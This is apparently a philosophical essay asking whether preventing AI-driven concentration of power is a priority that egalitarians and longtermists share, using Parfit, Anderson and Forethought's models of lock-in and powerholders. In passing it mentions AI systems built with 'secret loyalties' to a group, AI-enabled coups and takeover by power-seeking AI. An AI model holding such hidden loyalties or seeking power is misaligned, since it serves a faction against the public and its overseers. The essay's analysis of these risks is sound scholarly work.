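# Preventing AI-driven concentration of power as a priority shared by egalitarians and longtermists

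## The claim to be judged

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), power concentration means a small group of people gaining wealth, political control or control of AI systems that others cannot check. In the extreme case, a few people make all the important decisions about the future. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, notes that more than 800 million people live on under $3 a day, the three richest men together own about $1 trillion, and nearly six billion people have no free and fair elections in their country. Power is still fairly widely spread. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country produces more than a quarter of world output, and no company produces as much as 1%. The worry is that this spread depends on rulers and owners needing other people's work,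 and that sufficiently capable AI systems would end that need.

People with very different concerns share the worry. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) cites work on it both by political economists and by AI safety researchers. From this overlap some people draw a practical conclusion for anyone who has money or time to give and does not know which moral view is right. Their argument runs as follows:

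1. On egalitarian views, preventing AI-driven power concentration is valuable.
2. On longtermist views, preventing it is valuable too.
3. An option that is valuable on both views is a good choice for someone unsure between them.

So preventing AI-driven power concentration is a good choice for that person. A funder who accepted this could start evaluating grant applications without first settling the moral philosophy.

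### What gets concentrated

Someone can have wealth, political control or control of AI systems without having the others. The shareholders of an AI company could grow very rich in a country whose courts and elections still work. A head of government could use AI surveillance to stay in office without owning any AI companies. Control of AI systems means deciding who may use the most capable models and whose instructions those models follow. The heads of a laboratory could have that control for some time before it brought them money or office.

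Surveys of experts tend to combine these things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a 272-participant Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds. One of its risk categories covers the concentration of power and resources among those who own or can use powerful AI, the unfair distribution of benefits, and growing inequality in society. One expert commented on the global south falling behind the global north in AI infrastructure, and another on excess wealth and the housing crises of western countries. Neither described a few people taking charge of the future. A funder who saw a high score for that category would know that experts were worried, but not which of these problems worried them.

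*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study on European AI policy, addressed a narrower question about risks to democratic societies. Of the panelists, 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46% about disinformation, and 41% about algorithmic discrimination. Several also said they worried more about near- and mid-term risks to society than about long-term existential ones, so people who fear concentrated power are not necessarily longtermists.

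Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the extreme case in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Such entrenchment is usually called lock-in, which means that a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes effectively permanent. Concentrated power often does great harm without lock-in. For example, a monopoly can impoverish millions of people for fifteen years and then collapse, and egalitarians and longtermists may judge that episode very differently.

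### The two families of views

Egalitarian views give special weight to equality, to the worst off, or to people standing as equals. Telic egalitarians hold that inequality between people is bad in itself. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they care about the condition of the poor rather than the gap between rich and poor as such. Relational egalitarians want a society in which nobody dominates or is subordinate to anybody else. All these positions are compatible with caring about human extinction, but the argument is aimed at egalitarians who give it little weight, since those who feared it above everything would hardly need another priority to share with longtermists.

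Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are a main consideration, or the main one, in choosing what to do now. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, gives the usual argument that if all human lives count equally, then arguably future lives count too, and there could be many more of them than present ones. Longtermists therefore pay most attention to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They also worry about concentration of power because a dictatorship that never ended might be such a loss.

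Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias in criminal sentencing also leads longtermists to set that bias aside in favour of issues with larger effects on the future. The two families therefore have more in common than their priorities suggest, and some philosophers, including Andreas Schmidt and Daan Juijn, have looked for long-term reasons to care about economic inequality itself.

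### How much agreement a funder needs

Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral view is correct, rather than being unsure of the facts. Someone can know what two grants would achieve and still not know whether relieving a thousand people's poverty now is worth more than slightly lowering the chance of a permanent tyranny. One response is to look for a robust choice, an option that does well on every moral view one takes seriously, even if it isn't the best on any of them.

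The claim that egalitarians and longtermists agree about power concentration comes in three strengths:

- Shared approval: both count the work as good.
- Shared high rank: both place it above most of the alternatives.
- Shared first place: both put it at the top.

Egalitarians and longtermists both approve of many things, including clean drinking water and honest accounting, so their shared approval of a cause is of little use to a funder. A funder can spend the same money only once, so it has to know what else the money would have bought and how valuable that would be on each view. The argument's third premise is therefore weak if "valuable" means only "better than nothing".

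A funder needs egalitarians and longtermists to both rank preventing AI-driven concentration of power high, because only then does funding it do well on both views compared with other uses of the money. If both ranked it first, that would settle the matter, but this is more than the funder needs and is probably false. 80,000 Hours counts extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but rates takeover by power-seeking AI systems above it, and an egalitarian could well rank extreme poverty above it.

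A further difficulty applies to the claim at all three strengths. A cause is a problem area, such as power concentration, and an intervention is a particular thing one can fund or do about it. Money goes to interventions, such as a lawsuit, a team of auditors or a campaign for a bill, rather than to the cause itself.

Suppose there were only two grants to make against AI-driven concentration of power. One pays for a campaign to tax AI profits and share out the proceeds. The other pays engineers to search for secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. An egalitarian might rate the tax campaign among the best grants available and the engineers as middling, while a longtermist might do the reverse. Both would truthfully call power concentration a high priority, because people tend to judge a cause by the best thing they know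 to do about it, yet neither grant would be a high priority for both of them. Similarly, both could rank the cause first without ranking the same grant first. They could even both approve of the cause without approving of any of the same grants, if each thinks the other's favourite does harm.

A cause can also rank highly before anyone knows how to address it. 80,000 Hours gives power concentration its highest recommendation but admits that nobody yet knows what works, because so few people have tried anything. It also warns that badly executed plans could backfire, and says that most people should for now keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

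### Where the claim came from

The argument grew out of a dispute among people who work on AI. Some wanted to focus on existing systems and present problems such as biased algorithms, and regarded talk of superintelligence as a distraction. Others thought the possible effects of far more advanced AI mattered much more. Baum called the two groups presentists and futurists, and proposed that they look for activities that serve both goals, where "either position yields the same prescriptions". He suggested stronger norms among AI researchers of caring about social effects, technical research on making any AI more beneficial, and policy that covers all AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

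Baum was looking for agreement on activities, which is the kind of agreement a funder needs. But his two factions do not correspond to egalitarians and longtermists. Concern for equality had little to do with why many of his presentists avoided long-term questions. They were researchers who stayed away because these questions seemed speculative and might damage their reputations.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) identified four separate choices behind the labels "near-term" and "long-term": whether to study current or much more advanced systems, whether to look at immediate or distant impacts, how far to insist on well-understood problems, and how far to favour the most extreme ones. They traced people's answers partly to beliefs about the facts and partly to moral views. They observed that someone who believes in helping the worst off first is likely to work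 on AI and global fairness, whatever their position on the last two choices. They also asked whether injustices from today's algorithmic systems could have irreversible consequences for inequality. Such consequences would be an egalitarian harm on a longtermist timescale, and researchers who sort all problems into near-term and long-term will tend to miss them.

By 2023 the quarrel had a cruder public form, in which one camp supposedly cared about inequality and power imbalances and the other about extinction. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes this as a stereotype and says the main real difference is how likely people think AI is to escape human control. If that is right, many funders who feel torn between the camps are unsure about a factual question, which an argument about moral uncertainty would not settle.

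Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed from law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do while still disagreeing about why. They wanted to find out how far the two sides could work together in practice on AI policy. People can reach this kind of agreement on vague principles and still disagree over concrete policies, just as they can agree on a cause but disagree about interventions.

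Gideon Futerman made power concentration itself the common ground. In *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023, he argued that AI does harm only because developers build it and people choose to deploy it. He wrote that a very small number of companies make the choices that matter, without oversight. He took this unaccountable power to be the root cause of both existential and lesser harms.

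Futerman argued that it hardly matters whether current models are close to superintelligence or are "stochastic parrots", the critics' name for programs that string words together without understanding. If they are crude, companies are using the promise of something grander as cover for the damage they do now, and a crude system could still cause a catastrophe if someone connected it to nuclear command. If they are close to superintelligence, the companies are risking everyone's survival. The same people are responsible in both cases, and Futerman concluded that the remedies are also the same: slowing or halting research, reducing the hype, and greatly increasing public and government scrutiny. The tools he listed included controls on computing power, competition law, legal liability for harmful outputs and copyright suits.

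David Mathers, commenting on the essay, objected that the difference between the two situations matters a great deal. If the models are crude, he argued, the expected harm from developing them further is much smaller, and the benefits may well outweigh it, just as wind farms harm some wildlife but aren't bad overall for that reason. He added that a danger from nuclear command would call for a much more targeted response than a general attempt to block AI. Futerman replied that he was not convinced the expected harms differed by orders of magnitude. He also said he was addressing people who already thought the current path too risky, for whatever reason, and that the distinction doesn't matter very much to them.

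This reply works for a coalition, because people who have all decided to oppose the AI companies can campaign together without agreeing on how bad things are. It fails for a funder still choosing between power concentration, malaria and pandemics, because that choice depends heavily on the size of the expected harm. At its strongest, Futerman's case shows that egalitarians and longtermists would both approve of preventing AI-driven concentration of power.

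Another commenter, keller_scholl, doubted that the remedy was available. Futerman had pointed to technologies that public opposition held back, such as solar geoengineering and genetically modified crops. In reply, keller_scholl said that governments did not regard those as core national interests, but that the United States and China do regard AI that way. Futerman granted that this might be correct, but answered that large models might be no more useful to armies than narrower systems, and that neither state was likely to accept private developers' challenge to its power.

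A third reader predicted that both communities would agree that testing AI systems is important but disagree seriously about which tests to run. Futerman was content to have both kinds of test, partly because every extra hurdle slows the companies down. That is a fair answer if the aim is to slow them down and someone else pays for the tests. With a fixed budget, the communities would again disagree about which tests to run.

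The coalition idea has persisted since the exchange. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a similar case, centred on public anger at unaccountable AI executives. However, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) still lists the old complaint about distraction among the obstacles to collaboration.

Assessing the argument has to start with what each family of views objects to and the facts about AI that both objections depend on. The interventions come next, first those that neither side opposes and then those the two sides disagree about, followed by the question of whether the agreement is real. Rules for choosing under moral uncertainty come after that, because nobody can apply them without knowing how each intervention fares on each view.

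## Working out what egalitarian views object to

The argument's first premise is that egalitarians have reason to prevent AI-driven concentration of power. Telic egalitarians, prioritarians and relational egalitarians all do, but for different reasons, and some can accept kinds of concentration that others find intolerable.

Suppose there are three possible worlds, each with ten people. The numbers measure how well each person's life goes, not how much money they have.

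- World A: all ten people are at 10.
- World B: nine people are at 10, and the tenth, who controls the most capable AI systems, is at 1,000.
- World C: the tenth person is again at 1,000, but the other nine are at 5.

### Telic egalitarianism and the gap

Telic egalitarians object to the inequality in both B and C. They would object to it in B even if the nine never learned that the tenth existed.

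Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, tested that commitment by imagining a world where an ocean that nobody has crossed separates two populations. Either half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200, or everyone has 140. The average is higher in the unequal case. Anyone who still prefers the equal case because of its equality must think inequality is bad in itself, because neither population knows of the other and so the inequality between them can't cause envy, conflict or servility.

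Yet a telic egalitarian may prefer B to A. Parfit distinguished pure egalitarians, who care only about equality, from pluralists, who also think it better when people are better off. He thought that equality could not plausibly be anyone's only value. Pluralists have to weigh equality against well-being, and he saw no principled way to do it. In B one person gains 990 and nobody loses, so pluralists could reasonably disagree about whether it is worse than A overall. They could even disagree about C, where total well-being is 1,045, compared with 100 in A.

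Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is a well-known difficulty for this view. If a disaster wiped out the tenth person's whole advantage in B and helped nobody, a telic egalitarian would have to call the result better in one way. A pluralist can answer that causing such a disaster would be wrong, all things considered, but must still grant that something good came of it. Similarly, an AI policy that destroyed the owners' profits without passing them to anyone would have some value for a telic egalitarian and none for a prioritarian.

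Telic egalitarians also tend to care about inequality wherever it occurs. Parfit thought the view naturally covered everyone who ever lives, so that it is bad if Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are now. A gap between countries that own AI systems and countries without them would then matter as much as a gap within one of those countries. Some other egalitarians, whom Parfit called deontic, object to inequality only when it is an injustice that somebody commits, and often only within a single community. An American who held such a view could oppose the fortunes of American AI executives but have no egalitarian objection to poor countries falling behind. Parfit noted that because the largest inequalities are global, such egalitarians might favour less worldwide redistribution than utilitarians do.

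### Prioritarianism and the condition of the worst off

Parfit compared the prioritarian view to the effect of altitude on breathing. People high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them. Prioritarians likewise consider how badly off a person is, whether or not anyone else is better off.

Parfit stated the view only in words. The usual formula makes the value of an outcome the sum of g(u) over everyone in it, where u is a person's well-being. The function g is increasing, so a benefit always counts for something, and concave, so a benefit counts for less the better off its recipient already is. The choice of g determines how much priority the worst off get. The table evaluates the three worlds using a plain utilitarian sum and three prioritarian versions of g. Its last column gives the well-being the tenth person in C would need for C to be as good as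 A.

| g(u) | World A | World B | World C | Level at which C matches A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (plain sum) | 100 | 1,090 | 1,045 | 55 |
| square root of u | 31.6 | 60.1 | 51.7 | 132 |
| natural logarithm of u | 23.0 | 27.6 | 21.4 | 5,120 |
| −1/u | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.8 | none |

B scores higher than A in every row, and would for any increasing g, because one person gains and nobody loses. A prioritarian therefore prefers B, even though it has the kind of gap that "concentration of wealth" brings to mind.

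Whether C is better than A depends on how strong the priority is. With the square root, a small benefit to someone at 10 counts ten times as much as the same benefit to someone at 1,000, and C is still much better than A. With the logarithm, it counts a hundred times as much, and C is slightly worse than A. Even then, a large enough gain at the top would make up for halving nine people's well-being. For C to be worse than A however much the winner gained, the function would have to be something like −1/u, where no gain can raise the winner's contribution above zero.

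The tenth person's 1,000 in C is an amount of well-being, and money is very inefficient at producing well-being for people who already have a lot of it. The example therefore doesn't show that prioritarians would let AI owners impoverish everyone else as long as the owners did well enough. Schmidt and Juijn (2023), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, draw on research that found that doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points, whether the income goes from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $80,000 to $160,000. If that held at every income level, which is doubtful, an owner whose income grew a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, would gain about three points. If the tenth person in C has a more believable 30, total well-being is 75 in C and 100 in A, so C is worse than A even without giving priority to the worst off.

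World B is also less likely than it looks. Schmidt and Juijn cite a study in which poorer people were less happy when incomes were more unequal. Perceived unfairness and lack of trust explained the link, rather than lower household income. If so, the nine would probably not stay at 10 while the tenth rose to 1,000. In *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future*, Robeyns (2025) gives another practical reason to care about how much the richest have, arguing that humanity will not get much closer to ecologically sustainable development unless it deals with extreme wealth as well as poverty.

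A prioritarian who accepts all this objects to AI-driven concentration because of how it affects people who are badly off. Preventing it then competes with every other way of helping them, including giving them cash.

### Relational egalitarianism and standing as equals

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) criticised philosophers who thought egalitarians should compensate people for bad luck. She argued that they had lost sight of the social hierarchy that egalitarian movements actually fought. In her view, egalitarians should aim to end oppression and to build a community in which people stand as equals. Following Iris Young, she listed what they oppose: marginalisation, status hierarchy, domination, exploitation and cultural imperialism. For Anderson, two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles that the other can accept.

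The three lists of numbers don't determine which world a relational egalitarian would prefer. In A, one of the ten might command the other nine while living no better than they do, and she would object to that. In B, the tenth person might have one vote and have to obey the same courts as everyone else. Anderson asked that everyone have enough to avoid oppression and to take part in society as an equal, and she didn't think this required equal shares. She objects to great wealth once property is divided so unequally that some people live in abject dependence on others.

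On her account, what counts as enough depends on circumstances. If people came to need a capable AI system to contest a dismissal or get a hearing in public debate, having enough would presumably include access to one.

A relational egalitarian therefore objects directly to unchecked political control and unchecked control of AI systems, and to concentrated wealth mainly where it brings one of these. Her objection does not depend on lock-in. A ruler who used AI surveillance to escape elections would wrong the citizens from the first day, even if the regime treated them kindly and fell after fifteen years. She would still object if control passed from one person to a hundred while everyone else remained subordinate, whatever effect that change had on the long-run future.

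AI could also weaken one basis Anderson gave for people's claims on each other. She described the economy as joint production, in which even Michael Jordan could not make so many baskets if nobody swept the court. She expected most able-bodied adults to get what they needed by working. If AI systems did most of the work, owners would depend much less on other people's labour, and those people would lose their bargaining power and their claims as fellow workers. But Anderson thought people also had claims as citizens and as human beings, whether or not anyone needed their work. On her view they would still be owed equal standing, though they would have fewer ways to insist on it.

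### Abundance without political power

The views differ most over a society that is rich but unfree. Suppose a small group owns the AI systems that produce nearly everything. It pays everyone else a generous income and provides them with excellent medical care, but none of them has a vote that counts, access to a court that can overrule the group, or work they could withhold.

In the ten-person example, suppose the nine are at 100 and the tenth is at 1,000. With the logarithm, the total is 48.4, more than double the 23.0 of World A. A prioritarian who looks only at these numbers should strongly prefer this society to World A. A telic egalitarian would regret the gap of 900, but a pluralist could well think the improvement is worth it.

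A relational egalitarian could not accept this arrangement, because the nine live entirely at the mercy of the tenth. Anderson wrote that "private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression". On her view, the arrangement would be unjust even if the nine had voted to exchange their political rights for a guaranteed income. She held that a contract in which someone irrevocably gives up fundamental freedoms is void, because other people have a duty not to treat anyone that way, even with permission.

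Prioritarians could resist the deal in two ways. The first is to say that subordination is itself bad for people. Parfit allowed that one may think it bad for someone to be servile or too deferential, even if this frustrates none of their desires and never makes them feel worse. The nine would then be below 100. But on the logarithmic scale, World A would be better only if they were below about 6, so a lack of political standing would have to cancel nearly all the good in an otherwise excellent life. Few people who count benefits in this way would think it that bad.

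They could also doubt that the payments would last, since the nine have their income only as long as the tenth chooses to pay it. Suppose the nine would fall to 1 if the payments stopped. Weighting each total by its probability, a prioritarian who used the logarithm would still prefer the deal to World A unless the chance of a cut-off was above about 61%. One who used −1/u would refuse it once the chance was above about 10%. So a prioritarian's answer depends on how likely the owners are to stop paying, as well as on how much priority the worst off get. That likelihood makes no difference to a relational egalitarian, who objects to living at someone's mercy even if the payments never stop.

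A funder can't treat these views as a single egalitarian position. A public wealth fund that reliably shared out AI profits might give prioritarians most of what they want without changing who holds political control.

### Why some egalitarians give extinction little weight

Only a minority of the public is completely indifferent to human extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, while between 21% and 27% called it neither good nor bad. Egalitarians who give extinction little weight have several reasons for doing so, none of which follows from egalitarianism.

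Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that people who are never born have no complaint. Her argument rests on contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She counts the suffering, early death and distress of existing people as reasons against causing extinction, but not the absence of future births or the loss of civilisation. Johann Frick also denies that preventing future births is part of what makes extinction wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply that both philosophers assume that merely possible people cannot have a claim to come into existence, and that neither theory requires this assumption.

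An egalitarian need not take a side in that dispute, because it concerns who can have a complaint rather than how much equality matters. Even if Finneron-Burns is right, extinction would kill everyone now alive, including all of the worst off. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) describes the view that these deaths are the main thing wrong with extinction, and that it is therefore not much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. People who hold that view still regard extinction as very bad. Even without counting future people, reducing the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand would save 800,000 lives in expectation, since about eight billion people are alive today.

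Prioritarians have a further reason to care about those deaths. Parfit distinguished being badly off at a given time from being badly off over a whole life. On the whole-life version of prioritarianism, a poor child killed at five is among the worst off people there are, because the child has had so little life. On this view, the years the child loses would also have been among the most valuable benefits anyone could receive.

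Parfit's principles leave open how to count people who would otherwise be born later, because he compared outcomes that contained the same people, and extinction changes how many people there will be. Applying the prioritarian formula to extinction anyway gives arbitrary results. With the logarithm, World A scores 23.0 and an empty world scores zero, so extinction looks terrible. With −1/u, World A scores −1.0 and the empty world still scores zero, so extinction looks like an improvement. Adding 1 to every person's score would reverse that result by turning A's −1.0 into 9.0, without altering how A, B and C compare with each other. The verdict on extinction therefore depends on where the scale's zero is set, which the priority for the worst off does not determine. To settle whether future lives would add value, a prioritarian needs a theory of population ethics, which deals with how many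 people there should be and how good their lives must be.

Another argument for discounting is that an empty world contains no inequality and no domination. If only equality mattered, this would be a reason to welcome extinction. But pluralists, who also value other things, already refuse to bring about equality by ruining people's lives. Parfit quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but still wouldn't blind anybody. Extinction is levelling down on the largest possible scale, and pluralists can reject it for the same reason.

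Extinction would not even produce the equality claimed for it. If the telic view covers everyone who ever lives, past inequalities remain, and extinction adds a last generation whose lives were cut short. However, a very prosperous future would leave everyone alive today worse off by comparison, which a telic egalitarian must count as bad in one way. Again, only a pure egalitarian would prefer extinction for that reason.

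Relational egalitarians have their own reasons to object to human extinction. It would end oppression, but Anderson also wanted people to live together as equals, which extinction would prevent forever. A company that knowingly exposed everyone to a risk of death, without having to answer to them, would also hold the kind of power she objected to, so a relational egalitarian could oppose its conduct even if extinction never happened.

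Many people pay little attention to extinction because they think it unlikely. That is a factual belief, so an egalitarian who came to think the danger greater could change priorities without changing moral views. Others are wary of the political effects of focusing on extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes of extinction and their likelihood, reports critics who say that this focus draws attention away from catastrophes that marginalised and indigenous peoples are already suffering. It also reports a worry that such high stakes could be used to justify authoritarian government. Someone who opposes concentrated power has good reason to take that worry seriously. But it is an objection to particular ways of preventing extinction, and someone can share it and still think extinction would be a disaster.

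### Future people and permanent regimes

Someone can deny that people who are never born have complaints and still care about people who will exist. This matters for lock-in because if humanity survives for centuries under a permanent dictatorship, the people living under it could be poor and dominated. An egalitarian can object on their behalf.

In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) defends a version of this that doesn't depend on adding up the value of future lives. He argues that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist, and so have rights against people alive today. He illustrates this with a choice between using resources to limit climate change and spending them on trivial benefits for the present generation. In his view, choosing the trivial benefits wrongs people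 two thousand years from now because it fails to take account of their claims, even if some later generation repairs the damage before it reaches them.

Floris includes the social conditions for self-respect, such as just institutions and sufficient material resources, among the things that distant people can plausibly claim. He doesn't discuss AI, but anyone who helped set up a permanent AI-backed dictatorship would clearly be disregarding that claim. One objection is that the regime would affect who was born, so its later subjects would owe it their existence and could hardly complain of it. Floris replies that what people are owed as persons doesn't depend on which individuals they turn out to be.

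He doesn't treat future people as the equals of present people, though he notes that many philosophers, including Finneron-Burns, do. He reasons that expected personhood is valuable only because actual personhood is, so future people have a lower status until they are born. Their rights can still prevail when much more is at stake for them, but living people take priority when the interests are equally weighty. In a second version of his climate example, the same money could instead feed people who have long gone without adequate food, and he would feed them.

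An egalitarian who agreed with Floris would object to lock-in. But if a grant to prevent lock-in helped future people no more than a food grant would help people who are hungry now, that egalitarian would choose the food grant.

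## Working out what longtermist views object to

Longtermists, like relational egalitarians, would object to an AI-backed dictatorship that fell after fifteen years. But fifteen years is a tiny part of a future that could last millions of years, so they would mainly care whether the dictatorship had permanent effects. If the dictatorship never fell, they might count it among the worst things that could happen to humanity, even if the ruler killed nobody.

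### Losses without extinction

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives longtermists a way to compare such a loss with extinction. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. Its formula for the value of an action is:

impact = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- x is the action, and b is a baseline in which one wastes the money or time.
- Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding an existential catastrophe, with the action and at the baseline.
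- Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future in each case, provided that no such catastrophe happens.

The formula sets the value of a future with an existential catastrophe at zero. The expected value of acting is then PxKx, the expected value of the baseline is PbKb, and the difference between them has two parts. The existential impact, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the value gained by making catastrophe less likely. The trajectory impact, Px(Kx − Kb), is the value gained or lost by making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

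Preventing a permanent dictatorship could raise either Px or Kx in the formula. If the dictatorship destroyed most of what humanity could have achieved, it would be an existential catastrophe, and preventing it would raise Px. If it left people fairly well off but made everything somewhat worse forever, preventing it would raise Kx.

Forethought illustrates the difference with an imaginary choice about world government. Small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the chance that they cause extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation at all later times by 5%. If Kb is 1, the impact of forming the government is:

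(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

So a longtermist should oppose this government, even though it would prevent an expected 80 million deaths among people alive today. If the starting risk were above 5% and the harms were the same, a longtermist should support it. The 5% is an assumption in the example rather than an estimate, and nobody knows how to measure how bad permanent authoritarian control would be.

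How much the future can be improved depends on how good it would be anyway. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5–10% of what it might be. Will MacAskill, who co-wrote it, had earlier put it below 1%. These are personal guesses, but they show why some longtermists now focus less on survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and the future's expected value, given survival, is 10% of the best achievable. Removing all the remaining risk would add two percentage points of the best achievable value, while raising the expected value given survival from 10% to 20% would add eight. A funder would still need to know which of the two a grant could bring about more cheaply.

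### When survival should come first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that anyone trying to do impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. People who followed it would form the world government. They would oppose concentrated power where it threatened to cause a catastrophe, and otherwise ignore it.

Maxipok would be right if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and nothing people did could produce anything in between. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy. If it holds, a permanent loss of 5% of the future's value is impossible, so the only thing that matters much is moving the future from the low group to the high one.

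Some people believe in Dichotomy because they expect any decent civilisation to keep improving until it is nearly as good as possible. Forethought replies with the case of an immortal dictator, who could learn what is morally valuable and not care, or could avoid learning it so as not to change his mind. Others think there is a limit to how good a future can be, and that a hundred billion happy and free people living in peace would be near it. Any civilisation that did reasonably well would then be close to the maximum. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously.

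It is also possible that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, which would make an ordinary good future nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this. It points out that different groups could end up controlling different parts of space, so anything from none to all of the available resources might go to the best use. If so, the value of the future depends directly on how people divide power.

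Putting survival first would also make sense if only extinction had permanent effects. Suppose civilisation will last a million years, with its value spread evenly over that time, and the world government's effects fade after a thousand years. The loss is then 5% of a thousandth, or 0.00005. This shorter duration changes the impact of forming the government from −0.04 to about +0.01.

Forethought thinks that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, partly because AI systems could enforce a set of rules indefinitely. It also notes that anyone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects should worry less about AI takeover, because even if AI systems killed every human, their own civilisation would survive.

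### How many people should hold power

Longtermists who want to avoid permanent rule by one person still have to decide how widely they want power to be spread. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to work out the best number of powerholders, meaning people with a real share of control over how the future goes. Its author assumes that there is a correct moral view, which is the one the author would endorse on reflection, and that using twice the resources well produces twice the value. The simplest version of the model has three types of people:

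- Bodhisattvas are devoted to the right values, and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings.
- Rivals want vast resources for something incompatible with this, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- Easygoers might want a pleasant human society in the Milky Way but don't care much about the rest of the universe.

Suppose the powerholders auction off space. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, but distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. Nearly everyone gets most of what they want through this moral trade, an exchange between people who value different things. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals who all have equal resources, the future achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value. That is 25% for one bodhisattva and three rivals, and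 roughly zero for a group without bodhisattvas.

In this model, adding powerholders helps because each one is another chance of including a bodhisattva. Let p be the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population, q the proportion of rivals, and N the number of powerholders, drawn at random. The chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. When it does, the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p + q). Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the future as a share of the maximum:

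| Powerholders | Both types 1 in 10,000 | Both types 1 in a million | Bodhisattvas 1 in 10,000, rivals 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 43% | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | 50% | 50% | 1% |

When bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000 people, going from 100 powerholders to 10,000 raises the expected value from about 1% of the maximum to 43%. It reaches 50% with a million powerholders and then stays flat, because adding people at random brings in as many rivals as bodhisattvas. If rivals are far more common than bodhisattvas, the expected value levels off at a low percentage with only a few hundred powerholders.

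Nobody knows the true proportion of bodhisattvas. The author estimates that it is between 1 in 4 people and 1 in a million. This range comes from multiplying rough guesses for how many people have the right starting intuitions, reflect in the right way, and are committed enough to use most of their resources for good. If the proportion is 1 in 4, five people might be enough.

Powerholders could also jointly fund moral public goods, which everyone values a little. Forethought considers people who get one unit of satisfaction from each unit they spend on their own projects, and a smaller amount m from each unit anyone spends on the shared good. If N people each give one unit, each loses one and gains m × N, so the deal is worthwhile when N is at least 1/m. If m is one thousandth, the deal needs a thousand people. The author guesses that m could be anything from 1 down to one in a million, so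 adding powerholders keeps making new deals possible until there are about a million. This only works if that many people can coordinate, through a government or by making deals with each other.

Diversity may also improve how powerholders think about their values. A lone dictator could be surrounded by flatterers, whereas equals can tell each other that they are wrong. Most of that benefit comes from having tens or hundreds of powerholders instead of one. A larger group might also include someone who holds a rare moral view containing an insight that the others would accept if they heard it. The author expects this to keep adding value up to about 10,000 powerholders, since by then the group would probably include somebody willing to have AI systems search every known moral view for such insights.

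The case against having more powerholders is that one of them might be a destroyer, someone able and willing to ruin everything for everyone. A destroyer might set off a physical disaster that spreads through the universe, or threaten one to extort concessions. Suppose that bodhisattvas and rivals are both 1 in 10,000, destroyers are 1 in a million, and a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. The expected value is still 43% with 10,000 powerholders, but only 18% with a million. The author thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could ruin everything, so gives the danger less weight than the benefits of diversity.

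Overall, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000 to 1,000,000. The author concludes that preventing AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power by using AI systems in place of human supporters, is more important than preventing more diffuse kinds of concentration, such as rising wealth inequality. By the figures in the table's first column, a coup that reduced a million powerholders to 100 would lower the expected value from 50% to 1%, while growing inequality that reduced them to 100,000 would barely lower it.

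However, that ranking depends on the guesses. If bodhisattvas and rivals were each 1 in a million, which is within the author's range, reducing the number of powerholders from a million to 100,000 would lower the expected value from 43% to 9%. A longtermist who believed those figures would have good reason to worry about inequality too.

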